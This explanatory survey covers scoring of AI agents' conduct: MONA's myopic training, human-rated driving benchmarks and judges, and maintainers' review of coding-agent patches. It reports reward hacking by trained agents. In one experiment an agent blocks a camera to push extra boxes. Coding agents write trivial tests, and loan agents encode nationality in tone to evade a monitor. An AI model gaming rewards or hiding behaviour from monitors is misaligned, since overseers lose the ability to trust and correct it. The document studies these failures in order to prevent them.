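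Labels of this kind are of little use for judging conduct. If a coffee robot brushes someone's shoulder, and nine out of ten continuations from that point end with the cup delivered, the brush gets a label of 0.9. The robot is rewarded at each step, but the reward still measures only how likely it is to deliver the coffee.

*VersaPRM* (2025) uses labels that are closer to a judgement of conduct. A good step has to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before and a reasonable way to approach the problem. It can be good even if the approach eventually fails. A correct step that adds little, such as one that repeats known information, gets a middle grade.

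Researchers have also extended step-level scoring beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* trains a model to explain its verdict on each step of answering a question from retrieved documents. Each step must be logically sound and supported by the documents. For biology laboratory protocols, *BioPRM* (2026) gives a verdict on each step, a type of error, and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

Step scores aren't always reliable. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-level reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard datasets, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit their flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids learned scores by having a program check each step against a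 formal specification. This works only for properties that someone can specify, and much of how a task is carried out can't be specified that way.

### How MONA changes the objective

Even when step scores are accurate, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will accept a low score now if that leads to higher scores later, so it can still learn a long strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a way to prevent this. It trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its immediate step, and that reward includes the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later.

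Let *r* be the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. At step *i*, the two methods choose the action that maximises:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + the expected value of Σ *γ*ʲ⁻ⁱ *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ)
- **MONA:** *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *A*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

The sum runs over all later steps *j*, and *γ* is the discount factor. *A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

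One of the paper's experiments, Camera Dropbox, shows the difference. An agent on a grid of 16 squares earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Suppose the intended behaviour takes 5 steps and the trick takes 12. The intended behaviour then earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and the trick 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trick. In the experiment, MONA's approval was the number of points the agent could still expect if it behaved as intended from then on. A step towards the hole leaves four more steps, so it scores −0.01 for the step plus 0.96 for approval, which is 0.95. If a step towards the camera leaves six, it scores −0.01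 + 0.94 = 0.93. The agent therefore moves towards the hole, even though the overseer has never considered that anyone might block the camera.

On the podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan compared such tricks to investments while interviewing one of MONA's authors. An agent has to spend effort setting up the trick before the trick earns it a reward. If the set-up earns little immediate reward and the overseer sees no merit in it, training never reinforces it.

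### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that an agent trained with MONA left the camera alone, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block it. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent behaved as intended less consistently. Even with large errors, though, they could find a planning horizon that gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

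*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from a version of the experiment with neural networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the trick in 91.5% of attempts and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from the original study's released data, so they aren't an independent replication. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always used the trick, and MONA trained it to stop. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

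The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. The agents trained with MONA and those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards for each step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also affected what the agent learned about the first.

In the coding experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. They trained ten agents with each method and checked the programs against tests that the agents never saw.

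With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. When asked for a program that sorts a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. These agents earned high rewards but did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, because easier tests no longer increased their reward at the first step.

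In the loan experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

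Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents' scores stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality.

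The penalty apparently didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

Both experiments show why scoring steps isn't enough by itself. The ordinary agents also received a score for their first step, and they learned to do well on it while preparing to exploit the second. But each task had only two steps, and the researchers designed it to make a particular trick possible. The results don't show how well MONA would work on a long task, where an overseer would have to judge hundreds of steps.

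### Where the approval comes from

MONA's benefits depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues rank several possibilities, shown here from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The step would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The step looks useful if the agent carries on | The overseer must foresee how the agent could use it |
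| Forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, expect a good result | Forecasters may notice a trick and predict that it will succeed |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation, and it goes well | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and it goes well | Almost the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

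They expect the second option to be best in many cases. To test approval based on results, they had a separate, fixed model make a loan decision from each summary, and rewarded the summary if the decision was correct. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though it still optimised only one step. This result is also evidence against using eventual success to label steps.

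Approval based on foresight partly conflicts with work by Liang and colleagues on shopping chatbots, in which ratings became more accurate when people saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight may correct a single misleading answer but can reward longer schemes that lead to good-looking results. They prefer foresight, with other methods to catch misleading answers. The better choice may depend on whether the bigger problem is the raters' ignorance or the agent's ability to influence the result.

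Heath tried to learn the approval in Camera Dropbox from examples. One model predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another whether it belonged to the trick, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best agent never used the trick but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The method also requires examples of the trick, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to know the trick.

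### The costs, and replies to them

The overseer has to recognise good steps in advance. If a coffee robot waits at an empty junction because a crowd is about to leave a meeting room, an overseer who doesn't know about the meeting will mark the wait as wasted time. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the agent can explain its reasons, and that the overseer can spend far more time and money on a judgement during training than would be practical once the agent is deployed. But they acknowledge that explanations also give the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false.

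Some good strategies will look wrong however carefully the overseer thinks. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. Rejecting such designs, he says, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

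Farquhar and colleagues argue that this drawback is worth accepting when the reward may be wrong. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when a baffling strategy for running a business earns a high reward, the overseer can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in how the reward is measured.

MONA will also usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. This was an improvement in the coding and loan experiments, because the lost reward came from easy tests and hidden discrimination. With an accurate reward, it would mean worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss is limited if the approval equals the total reward that an expert could expect to earn after the agent's action. In that case, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step, it picks the action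 that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice. The proof requires accurate estimates of the expert's future reward, which real overseers rarely have.

In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They recommended it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They argued that penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to avoid the monitor, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

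MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does not guarantee that an agent will avoid schemes that span several steps either, since other parts of its training may have given the model a tendency to pursue them.

The designer therefore has to choose the size of a step carefully. If a whole coffee delivery counts as one step, the agent can plan a trick within it, and the overseer again has to judge complete attempts. If each small movement counts as a step, the overseer may approve every one and miss a fault that appears only over time, such as repeated tries at the same grasp or a missing security check. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided that no single step could do unacceptable harm.

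## Scoring driving against human ratings

People can judge a few seconds of driving fairly accurately, and many self-driving systems plan only a few seconds ahead. Their *planner*, usually a neural network, uses camera images and the car's recent motion to propose a path for roughly the next five seconds. Researchers often test planners on recordings of real drives. They stop a recording at some moment, run the planner to get a path, and score the path without driving it. This is cheap and safe, but the other road users in the recording can't react to the proposed path.

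### Why distance from a recorded path misleads

The simplest score is the *average displacement error*, the average distance between the planned positions and the car's recorded positions. It's a poor measure of driving because there is often more than one good way to drive.

Suppose some debris lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. Half of all drivers pass it 2 metres to the left and half pass it 2 metres to the right. At the debris, a planner that always goes left matches half of the recordings exactly and is 4 metres off in the rest, so its average error is 2 metres. A planner that drives straight into the debris is always 2 metres off, so its average error is the same.

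The error also ignores direction, so a path one metre from the recorded one gets the same error whether it gives a cyclist more room or hits the cyclist. A planner may even score well without seeing the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, in which continuing the car's previous motion gave strong results without any camera images.

Other scores use rules to check for collisions, progress and lane position. These rules need accurate data on every object nearby, which is hard to get for something like a flock of birds. They can also penalise a car for leaving the road when that is the only way to avoid a crash.

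### How Waymo collected its ratings

To address these problems, the self-driving car company Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset with human ratings. It contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as animals on the road, a cyclist losing control or a pedestrian directing traffic around roadworks. An automatic search of one sample of 6.4 million miles of driving picked out 6,888 miles, and people then rejected about 70% of what it found.

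For each recording, a labeller chose the earliest moment at which the critical event was visible and the car had begun to respond. An existing model generated up to 64 possible paths from that moment, and the researchers narrowed these down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. A trained rater picked three, at least one of them good and the others showing different kinds of behaviour, and scored each from 0 to 10. A path started with 10 points and lost:

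- 2 points for each fault of safety, legality or reaction time
- 1 point for needless braking or for inefficient progress

Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. The best path in each scene scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

How the deductions weigh different faults is debatable. A path with a single safety fault keeps 8 points, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Raters could also move through the recording and see what the other road users did next, which helped them spot collisions but may have introduced outcome bias.

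Waymo published the ratings for the 479 validation scenes but withheld those for the 1,505 test scenes so that it could rank planners on them.

### From three ratings to a score

A planner's path will almost never match one of the three rated paths exactly, so the *Rater Feedback Score* allows a margin around each rated path and checks the planned path against it 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the planned position may differ from the rated one by up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road at 3 seconds, and by up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The margins shrink at lower speeds, to half this size below 1.4 metres per second.

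Let *m* be the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance, or the same ratio along the road if that is larger. If raters gave the path a score of *s*, the planned path earns

*s* × 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0)

Inside the region, *m* is at most 1, so the exponent is 0 and the planner gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten for each additional multiple of the tolerance. The calculation takes the highest result over the three rated paths, averages the results for the two moments, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

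Suppose a fast-moving car's planned path is compared with a path rated 8, and is 1.2 metres to the side of it at 3 seconds and 2.16 metres to the side at 5 seconds. Each error is 1.2 times the tolerance at that moment, so the score is 8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5.0. If the planned path also lies within the region of a path rated 6, it scores 6 instead. The table shows how quickly the score falls when *m* is the same at both moments and no other rated path is near.

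| Error as a multiple of the tolerance | Score near a path rated 10 | Score near a path rated 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | 10 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 or more | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The score solves the debris problem in principle, since raters can give high marks to both the left and right paths. But a tolerance of 1.8 metres is about half a lane's width. If the path rated 10 is 2 metres to the left of the debris 5 seconds ahead, a planned path only 0.2 metres to the left of the debris still gets full marks for that moment, although the car would hit it.

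The floor also hides differences between bad paths. A planner that exactly follows a path rated 1 scores 4, and so does one that turns right where every rated path turns left. Nobody has rated the second planner's path, which might be a harmless detour or a fatal crash.

### What planners score

Xu and colleagues checked the score by improving a simple planner in ways that should help in rare situations. They trained it on the new scenes, gave it more cameras and let it sample several paths. Its score rose at each step, from 7.14 to 7.39. Asking raters about the planners' own paths would have been a more direct test.

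These were some of the results on the hidden test scenes by October 2025:

| Planner | Type of model | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network that predicts positions directly | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.78 |
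| Poutine | Vision-language model | 7.99 |

Across 19 submissions, the Rater Feedback Score was only weakly linked to distance error. The planner WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors but a much lower score than most others, and HMVLM showed the reverse pattern.

The recorded paths average 8.13 on the validation scenes. This score is a natural benchmark, but it doesn't exactly measure human driving because some of the recorded cars were driving autonomously. Planners have since come close. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) describes one that scored 7.96 on the validation scenes, just above the 7.91 of an earlier planner, RAP. By June 2026, a planner called VMA had reached 8.06 on the official test.

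### Training on the score

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the ratings for training as well as testing. They first taught a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then used reinforcement learning on the 479 rated validation scenes. For each scene, the model proposed eight paths, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

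This raised the score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, enough for first place in Waymo's 2025 challenge by a clear margin. But most of the planner's ability came from imitation. Before any training on ratings, it scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, and 7.95 without the Japanese driving.

AutoVLA also used reinforcement learning, with distance error as the reward, but Xu and colleagues report that it gained much less. They attribute the difference to the reward, which is plausible, but the two planners also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about a scene.

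Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why training on the score often gains little. The method that they and the Poutine team used turns each path's score *R*ᵢ into an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A planner trained on one recorded path per scene tends to propose nearly the same path every time. The scores of its proposals are then almost equal, which gives it little to learn from. Lu and colleagues tested four such planners by drawing 128 paths per scene and keeping the one with the best score. All four still scored below the recorded paths' 8.13.

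Their own planner learns to produce a path for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. The best of 128 paths spread over all eight averaged 9.14, so the planner could produce paths that scored well above the recorded ones. In reinforcement learning, it compared two paths per intention in every scene. Training on 338 scenes raised its score on 100 others from 7.70 to 8.21, while the four comparison planners gained between 0.04 and 0.32. The researchers used the same 100 scenes to choose when to stop training, so 8.21 is probably a little optimistic.

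Lu and colleagues also identify two ways a planner can exploit the score. The score checks positions only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the planner can swerve between those times. It also takes the maximum over the rated paths, so the planner can copy whichever well-rated path is easiest. For training, they therefore checked the path every second and replaced the maximum with a weighted sum over the rated paths, where a path with rating *y* has weight proportional to exp(0.3*y*).

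In a scene with paths rated 10, 6 and 4, the weights are about 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. If the three paths are far apart, copying the best one earns 6.8 points and copying the middle one earns 1.2, compared with 10 and 6 under the original score. The weighted score therefore favours the best path much more strongly. Training on the original score gave 7.99 on the held-out scenes. Checking every second did not improve this by itself (7.97), while a version of the weighted sum alone reached 8.15.

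One variant trained on a single predicted intention per scene. Its score kept rising on the training scenes but fell on the others. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, but with only 338 training scenes, it could also be ordinary overfitting.

### Looking for threats in high-scoring paths

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called FluidTest to argue that a planner can score close to 8.13 without driving as well as the cars in the recordings. Annotators see a planned path and the recorded "expert" path drawn over the same camera images, and say whether the planned path poses any threat that the expert path doesn't, or answer "not sure". A typical judgement takes about five seconds.

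AI agents then sort the added threats into 32 types, based largely on California's driver handbook, and people review the cases the agents can't settle. The researchers applied this to 151 of Waymo's validation scenes, after excluding scenes where the future was too uncertain, the expert just kept a constant speed or the path didn't line up with the images.

| Planner | Average distance error | Any added threat | Collision threat | Fault of driving quality |
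|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 29% |

The planner closest to the expert's path added threats most often. When the researchers divided the paths into ten groups by Rater Feedback Score, 40% of those in the highest group still added a threat.

Three paths with a perfect score of 10 show how this can happen. In one scene, the planned path and the path raters gave a 10 both fail to yield to a cyclist, while the expert yields. In another, both creep into a junction while the expert stays still. In the third, the highly rated path is a sensible left turn, but the planned path heads for the edge of the road and still falls within the tolerance.

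Only the third case is clearly an error in the formula. In the other two, Waymo's rater and the FluidTest annotators disagreed about what counts as good driving. FluidTest treats the expert's choice as the standard, so a planner that reasonably goes ahead where the expert waited may receive a fault. Waymo collected ratings of several paths because the recorded path isn't the only acceptable one.

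The word "threat" also covers more than danger. The driving-quality faults in the table include inefficient driving, pointless lane changes and drifting sideways for no reason, and they account for about half of Poutine's 65%. The figures imply that about 32% of its paths still had some other fault, such as a collision threat or a failure to give way.

Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. This statistic is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, 0.71 would mean that two researchers gave the same answer about 86% of the time. The two annotators from outside the project agreed less, apparently because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from a line drawn on an image. Two of the researchers had the same trouble until the instructions included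 more examples, which suggests that training would help the outside annotators too.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues also argue that in a good test, the same scenes should be hard for different planners. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP did. When the researchers instead took each planner's worst tenth of scenes by Rater Feedback Score, the overlap was only 25%. But Poutine added threats in 80 of the 151 scenes, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 53%, compared with 10% for the worst tenth. For the worst half of scenes by Rater Feedback Score, the overlap was 70%, almost the same as for threats.

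FluidTest doesn't show that training on the score made Poutine dangerous. Poutine's makers hadn't released the model, so the researchers built their own version, which scored 7.89 and matched Poutine before reinforcement learning. Finding out what the training did would require comparing the model before and after it in the same scenes. The study also lacks a human baseline. A second careful driver would sometimes choose differently from the expert, and annotators would presumably find added threats in some of those paths. If the ten groups were equal in size, the 40% figure for one planner comes from only about 15 paths.

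### Judge models for driving

Rating three paths per scene leaves most possible paths unrated, but a judge model could assess any path directly. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one for situations where EPDMS, a widely used rule-based score, tends to be wrong.

EPDMS is the product of several safety checks, such as for collisions and red lights, and a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. Expert human drivers average only about 0.9 out of 1. They lose points mainly for slow progress and poor lane keeping. A car fails on lane keeping when it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Drivers often have good reasons to leave the centre, such as making room for a stopped vehicle.

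Song and colleagues paired 5,730 human paths of this kind with alternatives that did better or worse on lane keeping or progress. Their judge, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, is given camera images and an overhead map and picks the better path. On 1,166 test pairs, it matched the human choice in 76%, compared with 55% for GPT-5 without special training and 41% for EPDMS. When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, the judge chose the same path in 82% of pairs.

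The 41% doesn't describe how well EPDMS does in general, because the researchers had selected pairs on which they expected it to do badly. One person, the paper's main author, labelled the whole test set and preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. Always choosing the human path would therefore have matched 78% of the labels, so 76% isn't a high score, although such a rule is useless for judging a new planner.

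*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a model and a set of rules. A vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant, and ordinary code then measures how well the path follows them. In simplified form, the score is

Σ *g* *w* *s* / Σ *g* *w*

where *s* is the path's score on a rule, *w* is the rule's usual weight, and *g* is 1 if the model considers the rule relevant and 0 if not. Suppose a car crosses the lane line to get round a stopped truck. It scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for progress and comfort, with equal weights. The ordinary average is 0.67, but it rises to 1 if the model switches lane keeping off. The design makes use of the model's grasp of context while avoiding its weakness at judging distances.

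To train DriveJudge, the researchers had annotators label 33,577 two-second samples of human driving in difficult scenes as reasonable or unreasonable. If annotators called the driving reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the researchers inferred that the rule didn't apply. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable sample, DriveJudge scored the reasonable one higher 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS.

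Sun, Xie and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing 304 that they considered ambiguous.

| Method | Matches human choice, all 1,166 pairs | Matches human choice, remaining 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41% | 57% |
| Always choosing the human driver's path | 78% | 71% |
| DriveCritic | 76% | 76% |
| DriveJudge | Not tested | 83% |

The counts suggest that this filtering changed the test more than intended. In 503 of the original pairs, the human path was slower than the alternative but otherwise equally good by the rules. The annotator preferred the slower human path in exactly 304 of these. The number of human paths preferred among the pairs left after filtering also fits the removal of those 304. If those pairs were removed, the faster path is always the right answer in the rest of this group, and the test no longer checks whether a judge can recognise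 when caution is justified.

DriveJudge gives current planners higher scores than EPDMS does, for example 0.92 instead of 0.87 for the best of eight. DriveJudge concludes that EPDMS's rules underrated these planners, while FluidTest suggests that existing scores overrate them. Both conclusions can be true, because FluidTest used rare scenes and a stricter standard. Part of the increase may come from DriveJudge's method, since switching off a rule that a path breaks raises that path's score. These studies did not use DriveCritic or DriveJudge as a reward for training a planner.

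### Learning from drivers who take over

Another kind of human judgement is a driver's decision to take control from the car. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) uses 11,162 such takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and after the driver took control. Problems with navigation, lane changes and avoiding obstacles caused most of the takeovers.

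Training the planner to imitate drivers' interventions teaches it to react late, because drivers often step in late. It also teaches the planner to abandon good plans, because drivers sometimes step in when the car's plan was fine.

Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by giving the planner a better path to imitate. They collect candidate paths for moments up to six seconds before a takeover. Some are the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others are the planner's original proposals and random variations on them. The best candidate should be an earlier correction if the driver was late, or one of the planner's proposals if the takeover was unnecessary.

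A separate network learns to score the candidates. In normal driving, it learns to favour the candidate closest to what the car actually did. Before a takeover, it mainly learns to rank the recorded path below the alternatives, with the loss

log[1 + exp(*s* − *s̃*)]

where *s* is the recorded path's score and *s̃* is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. The planner then trains on the best candidate if its score beats the recorded path's by a clear margin, and on the recorded path otherwise. In a sample of the training data, this replaced 34% of the paths before takeovers.

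The researchers tested the result in simulations rebuilt from other real takeovers. The original planner got through 70.9% of 587 scenarios, direct imitation raised this to 75.3%, and the new method reached 81.6%. The success rate rose most on unprotected left turns, where the car must cross oncoming traffic, from 42.6% to 72.3%. Direct imitation made the planner slightly worse when other cars cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic. In a related test, replacing the recorded path whenever another candidate scored higher gave 79.4%, compared with 81.4% when the candidate had to score higher by a set margin.

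Success here meant passing automatic checks, mainly for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, while the other traffic followed its recorded course. Although the takeovers are human judgements of how the car was driving, nobody rated whether the new planner was more considerate or more comfortable to ride in.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Training on drivers' corrections also passes on some of their driving style. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) used a driving simulator to test whether people want an automated car to drive the way they do. Participants first drove themselves, and later experienced an automated car driving in several styles, including one modelled on their own.

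Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did, and they tended to believe that they drove that way themselves. Asking people how they drive may therefore reveal more about what they want from a car than recording their driving would. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation, so someone who wants a cautious car at a junction may not want an equally cautious one on a motorway.

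## Judging code beyond its tests

What people want from code also depends on the situation. A quick fix that suits a private script may be unwelcome in a library that thousands of programs rely on. Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge, send back for revision or turn down. Most projects have automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check that it gives the expected results.

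Developers of coding agents use these tests to check outcomes. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, an agent succeeds if its *patch* (its set of changes) passes the tests, however the code is written. The tests can also give the wrong result. *The Verification Horizon* describes a task whose test required a misspelt message, so a program with the correct spelling would fail.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

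In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the tests with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. They didn't know who had written which patch. They were told to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

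As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. So they accepted roughly 40% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. These figures count every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which seems safe. When the maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems, they found only one problem where a valid solution had failed the tests.

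METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because they leave out the sampling error in the 68% rate, which comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

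Only part of the gap concerns conduct. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, which are bad outcomes that the tests missed. Others were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which is a matter of conduct. Patches that broke other parts of the program fall between the two, because the damage is a side effect, like the vase the robot knocks over, but more thorough tests could catch it. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, so a patch that was both faulty and badly written probably counts only as faulty. The number of rejections for code quality may therefore understate how common poor quality was.

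The mix of reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without working properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

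METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the patch after feedback. Better instructions might also prevent many complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and it mostly disappears if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when released.

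The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might do better. But Feng and colleagues found more recent agents neglecting security duties, which shows that code can still pass its tests without being carefully written.

### Turning expectations into automatic checks

Maintainers can't review the many thousands of attempts an agent makes in training, but some of what they look for is simple enough for a program to check. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as Vibe Checker, has 30 instructions about style and structure, each with a check that returns pass or fail.

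They started from more than 800 rules in Ruff, a *linter*, which is a program that flags questionable code without running it. They removed rules that overlapped or applied only in unusual cases. They also removed rules that were too easy, meaning that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them over 90% of the time and solved just as many problems. The final set has five categories:

| Category | Instructions | Example |
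|---|---|---|
| Style | 9 | Keep every line to 79 characters or fewer |
| Logic | 9 | Use at most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Describe the code in a particular standard format |
| Error handling | 4 | Use the current name for a type of error, not its older names |
| Libraries | 2 | Use Python's newer tools for handling files |

The researchers added five instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems from two existing benchmarks, one with everyday tasks and the other with contest problems. A language model chose instructions that were relevant to the problem and didn't contradict each other. The model under test received the instructions either all at once or one at a time, revising its code after each.

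When all five instructions came in one prompt, the best of the 31 models followed all of them in 46.75% of everyday tasks. The highest figure on contest problems was 40.95%. When the instructions came one at a time, GPT-5 did best, with 48.51% on everyday tasks and 50.14% on contest problems.

These figures are low mainly because small error rates compound. Claude 4 Opus, which scored 46.75%, followed 85.6% of the individual instructions. If failures were independent, it would follow all five instructions in a task with probability 0.856⁵, or about 46%. A maintainer has many more than five expectations, so an agent that meets each one most of the time will still regularly break some of them. Whether that matters depends on which ones it breaks, since few people would reject a patch because one line has 80 characters.

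The added instructions also made the code work less often. Models solved about 6% fewer everyday tasks on average with all five instructions in one prompt, and about 9% fewer with one instruction at a time. The tests may explain some of this drop. Zhong and colleagues note that certain tests work only with Python's older file tools, so a correct program can fail if it follows the instruction to use the newer ones.

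To find out whether people care about such instructions, the researchers turned to LMArena, a website where people choose between answers from different models. More than 800,000 votes on coding questions give each model a rating. The researchers compared these ratings with a mixture of two scores:

*α* × share of instructions followed + (1 − *α*) × share of problems solved

On everyday tasks, the mixture matched the ratings best with *α* at 0.4, or at 0.7 when only the order of the models counted. Instruction following predicted that order better than problem solving did, but on contest problems, problem solving was the better predictor.

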